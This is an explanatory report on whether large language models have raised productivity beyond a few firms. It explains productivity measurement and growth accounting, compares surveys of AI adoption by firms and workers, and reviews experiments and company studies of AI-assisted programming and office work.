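# Have Large Language Models Raised Productivity Beyond a Small Set of Firms? The Evidence on Output, Adoption, Investment and Financial Risk

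## What is a productivity gain, and how would one from AI show up in the statistics?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions, program and operate software. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known products built on them. More than a billion people use AI, many of them at work, and a handful of technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the data centers that run it. Many experiments find that LLMs speed up particular kinds of work, but economists disagree about whether they have made the wider economy more productive. Part of the difficulty is that statisticians publish several measures of productivity, and AI can change each for different reasons.

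Productivity is the ratio of what an economy, industry or firm produces to what it uses to produce it. Over long periods, productivity growth largely determines how fast incomes can grow. In a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago calculates that GDP per person would be about 7 percent higher after a decade if productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent.

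### Output per hour and value added

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), divides an index of real output (output adjusted for price changes) by an index of hours worked, including those of the self-employed and unpaid family members. The main US series covers businesses outside farming, which account for about 76 percent of GDP. It leaves out government and nonprofit institutions, so it would not change if an LLM saved time for a public school teacher or a nurse at a nonprofit hospital.

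For the economy as a whole, output means value added, which is the value of what a firm produces minus the goods and services it buys from others to produce it. Adding up value added instead of sales keeps statisticians from counting the same flour once at the mill and again at the bakery. The distinction matters a lot for AI because most firms buy it from other firms.

Suppose an accounting firm bills $10 million a year, buys $2 million of goods and services, and its staff work 80,000 hours. Its value added is $8 million, or $100 an hour. It then pays $200,000 for an AI subscription and does the same work in 76,000 hours. Billings per hour rise by 5.3 percent. Value added falls to $7.8 million, so value added per hour rises by only 2.6 percent, to about $102.60. The other half of the gain goes to the AI company, whose own value added grows by up to $200,000. National output per hour includes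 both halves, but the accounting firm's share depends on the price of the subscription.

The example also assumes that the firm pays for fewer hours. If the accountants finish early and take longer breaks instead, recorded hours stay at 80,000 and billings at $10 million, and measured productivity falls slightly because of the subscription. Saving time raises measured productivity only if it leads to more output or fewer recorded hours.

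Prices also make output harder to measure in services, where statisticians often infer it from revenue. Suppose the accountants halve their fees and complete twice as many tax returns. Their revenue is unchanged, so measured real output doubles only if the official price index records the cut in fees.

### Growth accounting

Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, are more skilled or are busier, or because the business has found a better way of working. Economists use growth accounting to separate these causes.

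Capital deepening is an increase in capital per hour worked. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a construction worker who trades a shovel for a mechanical excavator. Capital here includes software and research as well as machines and buildings.

Labor composition is the mix of skill and experience in the workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates it from workers' age, education and sex, and gives more weight to hours worked by higher-paid groups.

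Utilization is how intensively a business uses the people and equipment it already has. A restaurant with the same staff, hours and kitchen every night serves more meals when it is full than when it is quiet. Its output per hour is higher on the full nights, although nothing about the restaurant has improved.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate its growth as the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labor and capital. That remainder also includes the effects of anything they failed to measure. *Total Factor Productivity* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) lists technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources among the influences on TFP.

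The growth-accounting identity puts these together:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labor's share × growth in labor composition) + growth in utilization + growth in utilization-adjusted TFP

The shares are the fractions of total income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Economists use them as weights because they assume each input earns roughly what it adds to output. If capital earns a third of income, 3 percent more capital per hour should raise output per hour by about 1 percent.

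In a hypothetical economy, capital's share of income is one third. Over one year, output grows by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, so output per hour grows by about 2 percent. Capital grows by 4 percent, so capital per hour worked grows by about 3 percent.

| Component | Growth | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per hour | 3.0% | 1/3 | 1.0 |
| Labor composition | 0.3% | 2/3 | 0.2 |
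| Utilization | 0.3% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | what is left | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output per hour | | | 2.0 |

Half of the growth in this economy comes from extra equipment and software, and only a quarter from better technology and methods.

Two US agencies publish TFP figures, and they treat utilization differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves changes in utilization in TFP, so its measure would grow by 0.8 percent in the invented economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, a regional branch of the US central bank, removes them. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, describes the method, which estimates changes in labor effort and in the number of hours a week that equipment runs. The adjustment can reverse the sign of TFP growth. In the four quarters to mid-2026, the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*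 series grew 1.1 percent before the adjustment and fell 0.4 percent after it. The adjusted series is the better guide to technology, but it rests on estimates, and the bank notes that the quarterly version does not correct for imperfect competition or for some shifts of resources between firms.

The economics newsletter The Overshoot argues that capital deepening is not a productivity gain. In its view, better machines, like more education or harder work, do not make workers more efficient, because each uses more inputs to produce more output. By that standard, only TFP counts. The stricter standard is partly justified for AI, because output per hour ignores the cost of buying chips and replacing them when they wear out. Still, the worker with the excavator moves more earth in an hour, and output per hour is the measure most closely tied to wages and living standards. Both measures are useful,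 but growth in one should not be mistaken for growth in the other.

### Three routes from AI to the figures

AI can raise measured output before it helps any users, because spending on building a data center counts as investment, which is part of GDP. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) conclude that AI appears in the national accounts first as spending, with productivity effects arriving more slowly. They also show that total spending overstates AI's contribution to US GDP, which excludes imports, because the United States imports much of its AI hardware. A data center that costs $1 billion and contains $600 million of imported servers adds $400 million to US GDP. They calculate that in the first quarter of 2025, technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to US growth before subtracting imports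 and about 0.3 point afterwards.

Construction of this kind need not raise productivity, because it adds hours of work as well as output. If builders and electricians produce about as much per hour as the average worker, output per hour across the economy stays about the same. The construction also doesn't change how other businesses, such as a nearby law firm, do their work.

The second route is capital deepening, in which businesses acquire new software and equipment that help their employees produce more per hour. The third is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), in which a business finds a better way to work and gets more from the same people and equipment. For example, it might have an LLM draft routine letters and move staff to harder cases. Both routes raise the hourly output of those who use AI, whereas spending on construction changes only what builders and their suppliers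 do.

National capital deepening is weak evidence that ordinary firms have better tools, because a finished data center raises national capital per hour even though it belongs to one of a few very large companies. National output per hour can also rise because of the AI industry alone. Data centers employ few people for the revenue they earn, so when their owners sell subscriptions to consumers or computing time to foreign firms, US output rises with few extra hours. When the owners sell to American businesses, the accounts treat the service as an intermediate input, and GDP rises only to the extent that the AI company's extra value added exceeds any loss of value added at its customers.

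Statisticians may also credit AI's gains to capital deepening when they belong to TFP, or the reverse, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). If they underestimate how quickly chips and software improve, for instance, they count too little new capital and attribute too much growth to TFP. Firms also spend heavily on retraining and reorganization that the accounts do not treat as investment. This omission can hide early gains and exaggerate later ones, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

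### When output per hour rises because hours fall

Measured productivity, or output per hour, rises when firms cut hours and output holds up. Firms cut hours for many reasons unconnected with AI, including weak demand, high interest rates and a shortage of workers. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour in the United Kingdom rose by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Output grew by 2.0 percent, and a 0.5 percent fall in hours accounted for the rest.

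A cut in hours can change every term in the identity. If a firm cuts hours by 2 percent and keeps the same equipment, capital per hour rises by about 2 percent. With a capital share of one third, the accounts show roughly 0.7 point of capital deepening. The remaining staff may also work harder for a while, which raises utilization. Firms tend to let go of their least experienced staff first, which improves measured labor composition even if no worker becomes more skilled. US labor composition improved by 2.8 percent in 2020, when businesses shed less-skilled workers during the pandemic, then worsened by 0.8 percent in 2021 as the economy reopened.

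So several explanations fit a year of strong output per hour and flat employment equally well, and machines replacing people is only one of them. Telling them apart requires looking at the components, and at whether the firms and industries that use AI are the ones where output per hour rose.

### Quarterly rates and revisions

News reports usually give the annualized quarterly rate, which is how much productivity would grow in a year if the latest quarter's pace continued. A rise of 0.9 percent in one quarter compounds to about 3.6 percent over four. The four-quarter rate compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. The two rates were quite different for US labor productivity in the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the annualized rate, while the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business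 productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the four-quarter rate.

Annualizing also magnifies errors. If the first estimate of a quarter's output is 0.25 percent too high, the annualized growth rate is too high by about one percentage point. Errors of that size are common. The March release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent, and by August the bureau had cut the figure to 1.6 percent. The bureau also revises hours. In the March release, it lowered its count of hours for six consecutive quarters in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity.

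### What "beyond a small set of firms" requires

Many economists suspect that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer did. According to Soto and colleagues, such a technology usually gets better and cheaper first, then firms adopt it and invest, and national productivity rises last. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth picked up in the following decade, and his remark is now the standard reference for any technology that seems widespread but has no visible effect in the data.

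Even that pickup was hard to recognize while it was happening. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) describes a statistical model that, with today's data, clearly places the late 1990s in a period of high growth. With data only through 1997, the signal was much less certain. Weak national figures during the first years of a new technology are therefore poor evidence that it has failed, though they are also no evidence that it will succeed.

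If LLMs have raised productivity beyond a small set of firms, the gains should appear at typical firms as well as in the average. If five of a hundred equally sized firms raise output per hour by 20 percent and the rest stay the same, the average rises by 1 percent but the median firm gains nothing. Studies that report only averages can therefore miss how narrowly the gains are spread.

The gain should also appear in many industries. Syverson measures an industry's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of hours worked. An industry with 5 percent of the hours and productivity growth of 10 percent a year adds half a percentage point to the national rate. That would look like a large national acceleration even if productivity in the other 95 percent of work had not changed.

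The gain should also appear in the national totals, because gains at individual firms may not add up. A firm that uses AI may grow by taking customers from one that does not. Soto and colleagues point out that a 10 percent improvement at one task need not produce a proportional gain for the firm if the bottleneck is elsewhere. The national evidence would be several years of faster growth in output per hour that fuller use of existing staff and equipment, cuts in hours and the AI industry's own expansion could not fully explain. This test is the hardest to interpret when the effect is small. The March 2026 revision to hours changed estimated US productivity growth for 2024 by 0.2 percentage point. If AI adds only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage point a year, national totals cannot yet confirm the effect or rule it out, so any conclusion has to rely more on evidence from firms and industries.

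## How many firms and workers use generative AI, and how much?

Only firms that use AI can gain from it directly, so the number of users limits how widely any gains could have spread. Surveys measure the adoption rate (the share of firms or workers that use AI at all in a given period) and the intensity of use (how much they use it, in hours, tasks or money). Estimates differ widely even for the adoption rate. In late 2025 the Census Bureau put it at 18 percent of US firms, while 69 percent of the firms in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta used AI.

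### Counting firms

The Census Bureau's figure comes from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees. The bureau divides them into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, so each business receives a questionnaire every 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes more detailed AI questions added to the survey over the winter of 2025–26, reports that about a tenth of businesses reply. Around 117,000 answered during those months, enough to calculate separate rates by size and industry. But if AI users are more or less likely than other businesses to reply, the rates will be biased however large the sample is.

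The bureau has changed its main AI question twice. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent to about 10 percent by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 18 percent. Most of that jump reflects the new wording. A furniture maker that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Among five large industries compared in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff note (Allen 2026), manufacturing had the biggest proportional jump, to about two and a half times its old rate.

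The old question was also an unreliable measure of the trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census data in which AI use at large firms appeared to be falling. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the broader question, AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

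The share of all US employers that report using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Census Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and noted that AI was the former name. It also gave new examples, including generative tools for marketing and coding. The new name has apparently made little difference, as the rate was 24.2 percent in the first survey with this wording and 25.0 percent in the next, which covered the two weeks to November 1.

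Large firms use AI at much higher rates than small firms, but the smallest firms do not have the lowest rate. Averaged over the six surveys to early October, 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant increase among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, so most of their gain came after that.

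Differences between industries are at least as large. In spring 2026, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, compared with 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail. At the end of 2025, 8 percent of hotels and restaurants used AI.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

In a November 2025 Atlanta Fed survey of 1,032 business executives, 78 percent of firms, weighted by employment, used AI. This weighting counts a firm with 1,000 employees a hundred times as much as a firm with ten, so the figure approximates the share of employees who work at a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves.

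The table shows the effect of weighting by combining Allen's figures for the distribution of US firms and employment with the October 2026 Census rates. The rate for firms with 1 to 49 employees is approximate because the Census Bureau publishes four separate rates for that range, all between 21 and 24 percent.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
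| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |
| **All, counting each firm once** | | | **about 23%** |
| **All, weighted by employment** | | | **about 34%** |

Firms with at least 250 employees add only 0.4 percentage point to the first total (0.9 percent of 40.7) because there are so few of them, but they add 22.9 points to the weighted total because more than half of employees work for them.

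Allen suggests that the estimates diverge mainly because surveys sample different firms and count them differently, but this cannot be the whole explanation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives an employment-weighted Census rate of 32 percent for the winter of 2025–26, compared with 18 percent when firms are counted equally. Weighting by employment therefore narrows the gap between the two surveys only from 60 points to 46.

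Part of the remaining gap comes from how the surveys define AI. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven technologies that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, so a warehouse with robots but no chatbot could count as an AI user. Firms that used LLMs accounted for only 54 percent of employment. That is still 22 percentage points above the employment-weighted Census rate, even though the Census question covers every kind of AI.

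The surveys also differ in who answers them. An executive may know more about AI use across a company than whoever fills in the Census form, and 10 to 11 percent of Census respondents in late 2025 said they did not know whether their business used AI. But senior managers are under pressure to show that they are adopting it. Allen adds that Census respondents may still think the question refers only to substantial use, as the original wording implied, and not count employees who occasionally ask a chatbot for help.

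The Census rate is the better estimate of the share of US firms that use AI, though it is probably too low. The Atlanta Fed's figure of 69 percent is unweighted and comes from a sample that overrepresents large firms. More than a quarter of the businesses in the sample have at least 250 employees, compared with fewer than one in a hundred nationally.

### Counting workers

Surveys of workers avoid relying on one person to answer for a whole company. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that usually gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses a quarter. They ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering yes rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 41 percent in November 2025. In the newest wave, from May 2026, it was 45.2 percent, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial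 Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

The polling company Gallup asks people how often they use AI of any kind. In 2023, 21 percent of workers used it at least occasionally. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reported that the share using it at least a few times a year rose from 46 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 50 percent in early 2026, when the sample was 23,717. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) put the share at 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with 16 percent using AI daily.

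| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Late 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | One person per business | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms | 25% (to November 1, 2026) |
| Atlanta Fed | Executives | Any of seven AI technologies | 78%, weighted by employment | No later figure |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for the job | 41% of workers | 45% (May 2026) |
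| Gallup | Employed adults | AI at least a few times a year | 46% of workers | 53% (third quarter of 2026) |

The worker surveys suggest that the Census Bureau misses some use. In its winter questions, firms where staff used AI for work tasks accounted for 41 percent of employment. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers reported using generative AI. The first figure should be higher than the second, because most firms with some AI users also employ people who don't use it. If half the staff used AI at every such firm, those firms would need to account for 82 percent of employment to produce the workers' figure. Either many Census respondents don't know that their colleagues use AI, or the online survey of workers overstates use.

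Both are probably true to some extent. People who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with software than the average worker, and some of the industry results are surprisingly high. According to FRED, 69.5 percent of workers in professional services used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, which is plausible. The rate for construction workers was 43.5 percent, down from 51.4 percent a quarter earlier. A drop that large is more likely to come from a small sample than from a real decline in use.

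### Hours, tasks and business functions

An adoption rate counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as a programmer who works with one all day. Frequent use is much rarer. In late 2025, about 12 percent of workers used AI daily, according to both Gallup, as reported by Fortune (2026), and the Real-Time Population Survey. Among the Atlanta Fed's respondents, 35 percent used AI for up to an hour a week and 29 percent for between one and five hours. Executives in the four-country survey reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) averaged 1.5 hours a week.

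The best single measure of how intensively the whole workforce uses generative AI is the share of working hours in which people use it. This counts hours with some help from AI, not hours saved. The share was 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, or about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week. That average includes workers who never use AI. If all the assisted hours belong to the 39.2 percent of workers who had used it in the previous week, those workers averaged about 16 percent of their time, or a little over six hours a week.

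Workers also use AI for few of the tasks in their jobs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers for their occupation, then showed them the ten tasks that a government database rates as most important to that occupation. The workers marked the tasks they regularly performed, then the ones they used AI for. Nearly 14,000 people took part between August 2025 and May 2026.

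The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80 percent of occupations. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks had AI use above 50 percent among the people who perform them. Reading documents for technical information, one of the tasks with the most AI use, reached 61 percent. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients. In occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, such as information security, different people use it for different parts of the job.

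The paper calls this pattern "widespread but shallow", and the Census data on firms are similar. In Bonney and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 percent of users, followed by strategy and business development at 45 percent and information technology at 41 percent. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 percent reported using it for writing or editing, and about half for searching for information or analyzing documents. Two thirds of the firms that used AI said it only helped with existing tasks and did not replace any or create new ones.

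Which functions use AI matters as much for productivity as how many do. A restaurant chain that uses an LLM for its advertising has adopted AI by the Census definition, but its kitchens and dining rooms, where most of its staff work, operate as before.

### Which organizations use ChatGPT most

Usage records avoid the memory errors that affect surveys, but each AI company's records cover only its own customers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organizations buy and manage centrally. OpenAI employed or paid all five authors.

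They compared a sample of US public companies that had bought the product with public companies that had not. The median buyer had 2,934 employees and annual revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for the median non-buyer. Within the same industry, companies in the top 5 percent by revenue were 11 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest. Buyers had also spent more on research and, at least when technology companies are included, on organization and administration. The authors warn that early adoption by firms with these advantages could widen productivity differences between companies.

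In OpenAI's data, however, larger buyers used ChatGPT less per employee, and a smaller share of their staff used it in a given week. This is another reason not to treat an employment-weighted adoption rate as the share of people who use AI, because that rate gives the most weight to large employers, which are also the most likely to buy the software.

Both technical and non-technical staff at these companies used ChatGPT. Six months after adoption, engineers and other technical workers made up about 11 percent of weekly users at the average firm, and executives, founders and partners made up 9 percent. Early-career workers who used ChatGPT sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. The authors did not know how many employees worked in each role, so they could not tell whether, for example, engineers were more likely than accountants to use ChatGPT.

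The study also counts a company that has bought only a rival's product as a non-adopter. This matters more in 2026 than before, because Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software.

### What firms pay

Ramp can see whether its customers pay AI companies, so its index measures purchases directly. More than half of those customers paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That is about twice the Census rate, even though the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, which businesses could count in their answers to the Census Bureau. The most likely explanation is that firms that choose Ramp are unusually keen on new software. The index is more useful for comparing AI providers and following trends than for estimating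 how many American businesses pay for AI.

The typical US employer probably pays nothing for a separate AI product. Only a quarter report any use, and even if every business that answered "do not know" were a paying user, payers would still be a minority. Some of the others pay indirectly, through higher prices for office or accounting software with AI features. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review of the evidence mostly completed in June 2026, that most firms were not using AI very intensively or at all.

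Ramp's index records whether a firm pays for AI, but not how much. A dentist with one subscription counts the same as a software company whose coding agents run all day. AI companies often charge heavy users by the token, a small unit of text, so spending could be far more concentrated than adoption. Allen raises the possibility that a few uses, such as software engineering, consume enough tokens to support much of the investment in AI. If so, AI companies could earn large revenues even while most of their customers' employees hardly use the product.

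### Did use deepen in 2026?

The share of workers using generative AI grew in 2025, but the proportion of users who used it daily hardly changed. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of workers using it at all grew by 31 percent in the year to November 2025, and the share using it daily grew by 32 percent. In Gallup's figures for 2026, daily use grew faster than overall use. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the share of workers using AI at least a few times a year grew by about 15 percent, from 46 to 53 percent, while the share using it daily grew by about a third, from 12 to 16 percent.

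Usage at OpenAI's business customers also increased sharply. The number of tokens that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose about fourfold among organizations that had already bought the product by June 2025, so they accounted for roughly half of the growth. Tokens are an imperfect measure of use, because the count also rises if a new model writes longer answers to the same questions. Growth accelerated in early 2026 for both old and new customers, which suggests that it was partly due to changes affecting all customers, perhaps in the product itself.

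Data on working hours show a smaller change. The share of hours assisted by generative AI rose about 54 percent, from 4.1 percent in the second half of 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used it in the past week rose by 39 percent. AI-assisted hours per weekly user therefore rose by only about 10 percent, and roughly three quarters of the growth came from additional users. These figures end in the spring, so they miss most of the increase in daily use that Gallup found.

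As of late 2026, AI use is common among workers and large employers, but most firms still report none. Use is shallow almost everywhere, as Soto and colleagues also described it in July, though less so than a year earlier. Bick and colleagues expect intensity to keep rising, because workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. Some of that difference may exist because the most enthusiastic workers started first, in which case later adopters may not catch up.

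## What do studies of individual workers and tasks find?

Most studies of individual workers find that generative AI speeds up particular tasks or lets people complete more of them. The results range from a 19 percent slowdown in one trial of programmers to a tripling of output among the heaviest users at one software company. Better tools explain some of that range, and the rest depends on who takes part, which tasks they do and what the researchers count as output.

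### Experiments with early tools

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-service agents at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour. According to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated research review by the economist Alex Imas, the job suited the tool because the work is mostly text, its results are easy to measure, and past conversations contain know-how that the assistant can pass on.

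Randomized trials found gains in other office work too. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks, such as press releases, and let some of them use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group finished sooner, and graders who did not know who had used it rated that group's work higher. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran a similar trial with 758 management consultants. On tasks that GPT-4 could do well, consultants who used it worked 25 percent faster. On work beyond its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted its wrong answers.

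The largest early trials with programmers took place at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Cui, Demirer and colleagues gave a random selection of nearly 5,000 developers access to an early coding assistant that suggested code as they typed. Imas reports that developers with access completed 26 percent more pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. They also made 14 percent more commits, the smaller batches of changes that make up a pull request. However, the success rate of their builds, the step that turns code into a working program, fell by 5.5 percentage points.

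### METR's slowdown and its follow-up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. This gap is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers to estimate their own gains.

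The slowdown probably doesn't apply to newer tools. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero.

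METR thinks these figures understate the true speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Task times also became less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent finished the task.

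METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. Some developers' refusal to work without AI supports that conclusion, but it can't show how large the speedup is. These developers expect to lose time without AI, and METR's first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong.

### A company that ordered a doubling

Company records avoid some of these problems because they include everyone's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer.

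Pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The increase was even larger among the 246 developers active in both periods, so changes in staff do not explain it.

AI's share of the doubling is less certain. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and kept rising with use, reaching an estimated gain of 46 percent by April 2026. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for users and non-users at the same time. Some of that may also be due to AI, such as the automated reviewers that checked everyone's code, so they estimate that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its original level.

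Even the lower figure depends on the statistical method. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, give average gains of roughly 14 and 18 percent, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The authors argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

An official target also gives people a reason to inflate the count, for example by splitting one pull request into two. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But larger pull requests are weaker evidence against inflation than they seem, because coding agents tend to write longer code than people do.

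The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. But the share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Even so, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The steady revert rate makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it would not include faults that nobody has noticed yet.

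This company was close to a best case. It put no limit on spending, and by April 2026 its bill for Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, was $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request. It also had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12 percent and not statistically significant. Companies that mostly maintain old software may therefore gain much less. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also used mature projects.

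### From code written to software people use

A pull request is only one step toward a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used these tools.

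The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take on a whole task and return a finished pull request. The table shows how much each type of output had increased 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
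| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The last column adds the separate estimates for the three generations, so it describes a developer who adopts all three and gets the full benefit of each. Releases are versions of a program that developers publish for others to use. Autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves, so they contribute zero to the releases figure.

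The gain shrinks because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues model this as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output from the previous stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

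Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to the output of the previous stage, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete results is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. With σ this low, extra code is of little use without extra reviewing.

With these values, a 228 percent increase in lines of code raises the number of files changed by about 54 percent. Repeating the calculation for the four remaining stages gives an increase of about 9 percent in releases, close to the 10 percent in the table. If AI could write unlimited code but people worked no faster at the later stages, releases would rise by only about 9.5 percent. The model is crude because it uses the same two values at every stage. But it helps explain why agents increase releases more than autocomplete does, because agents also help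 with later stages such as preparing pull requests.

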